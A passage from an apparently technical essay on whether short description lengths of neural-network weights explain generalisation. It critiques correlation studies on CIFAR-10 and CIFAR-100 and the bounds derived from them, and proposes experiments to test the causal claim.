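Sterkenburg's second reply is that the guarantee is useful even to an unlucky learner. For a hypothesis from an early class, the training error is a reliable sign of the true error. If it is low, the learner can proceed, and if it is high, the choice of classes was bad and the learner should go "back to the drawing board". This is sensible advice, but a code designed after looking at the data is no longer fixed in advance, so the learner needs either fresh data or a list of alternatives drawn up beforehand.

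I find no reply in this exchange that rescues simplicity in the everyday sense as the source of the guarantee.

 The code has to suit the data, and only measurements can show whether the usual codes for weights do.

### Do shorter descriptions go with smaller gaps?

Yang and colleagues provide the largest set of measurements. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the prequential regret with the generalisation gap. The prequential regret is the prequential code length minus the code length under the final network. They included only networks that got more than 85% of their training labels right. The table gives two correlation coefficients, Pearson's for a straight-line relationship and Spearman's for agreement in rank. The figures for the other measures come from Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), who trained networks with the same settings.

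| Measure | Pearson, gap in loss | Pearson, gap in error | Spearman, gap in loss | Spearman, gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Information in the layers about the input, averaged | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Weights and layers combined | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

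The regret does best in every column, though its lead in ranking the gaps in loss is small. The 540 networks also cover only 27 settings, which are combinations of three depths, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The rest are repeats with different random seeds and samples of 15,000 images.

On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks that varied in depth, strength of weight decay and rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The correlations again exceeded 0.9. The three underfitted networks with negative regret also had small gaps, so they fit the trend, and such extreme points can raise a Pearson correlation. Their small gaps mean only that they did about as badly on new images as on the training images, so a small gap alone does not show that a network performs well.

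A more basic problem is that the regret is partly a measurement of performance on new data. Because the prequential code predicts labels before training on them, the regret divided by the number of labels is

average loss on labels not yet seen − final loss on the training labels,

while the gap in loss is

loss on test labels − final loss on the training labels.

The second terms are identical, and the first terms are similar. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained on more than half of the images predicted nearly half of the labels. One would expect a high correlation even if the description length of the weights played no role. A fair comparison, which Yang and colleagues did not include, would hold out the last block, about an eighth of the images, and use the difference between its loss and the training loss. If that difference tracked the gap equally well, the coding interpretation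 would add nothing.

They also derive a bound on the test error from the regret, but it can never exclude any outcome. In the proof, they pool the training and test examples and split them at random, so the code has to specify the split as well as the network. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, specifying the split takes about 39,000 bits. The worst possible outcome is a network that gets every training example right and every test example wrong. Only one split produces it, so its probability is about 2^(−39,000). The bound excludes an outcome only if its probability is below 2^(−39,000) multiplied by δ/2 and by a further factor that shrinks as the regret grows, and no split is that improbable. Their PAC-Bayes version for random training has the same defect. The study is therefore evidence for a correlation but does not provide a useful guarantee.

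The evidence from other codes is less favourable. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the networks with the shortest variational codes were small and inaccurate. A better test would use a code that doesn't depend on predictions of unseen labels, such as rounding followed by entropy coding, and measure it on hundreds of networks that all fit their training data equally well.

### Does a short description cause a small gap?

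Changing the weight decay or the dropout rate can alter both the description length and the generalization gap, even if neither affects the other. The correlations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 cannot rule this out, because the experiments varied only such settings.

The length of the weights as written cannot be the cause of performance on new data, because this length can differ between networks that make the same predictions. Only a length that is the same for all such networks could be the cause.

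The formal-language experiments come closest to deliberately intervening on description length. Abudy and colleagues got better results on test strings by minimising description length than by using the standard penalties, but the networks were tiny and the objectives differed in other ways besides the length they favoured. Scherlis and Belrose intervened on generalisation instead. Their deliberately bad image classifier had a smaller volume, and so a longer description, than a normal one. This shows that making a network generalise badly can lengthen its description, but doesn't establish that the effect also runs the other way.

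One way to test the causal claim is to lengthen the description while keeping the original task the same. Two groups of networks could train on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images plus 10,000 images of pure noise, with the noise images labelled randomly in one group and by a simple rule, such as average brightness, in the other. Memorising the random labels adds about 33,000 bits that no compressor can remove if the compressed network must still classify the noise images correctly. For a network that otherwise took 1,000 bits, this would raise the Occam bound on the gap between training and test error for the original task from 8 to 49 points. If both groups fit the photographs equally well and then do equally well on new ones, a longer description does not by itself cause a larger gap. A difference would be harder to interpret because random labels may also make training more difficult, so the experiment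 would need networks of several sizes.

A second experiment could separate the effect of description length from that of simplicity. Researchers would train some networks with a penalty based on an ordinary code, such as a bell-curve prior centred on zero, and others with a penalty based on an odd code, such as the same prior centred on the weights of a network that had memorised random labels. They would then compare networks from the two groups with the same training error and the same description length, each under its own code, so that the Occam bound is identical for both. If the networks with the ordinary penalty still did better on new data, the cause would be which networks the code favours rather than the number of bits.
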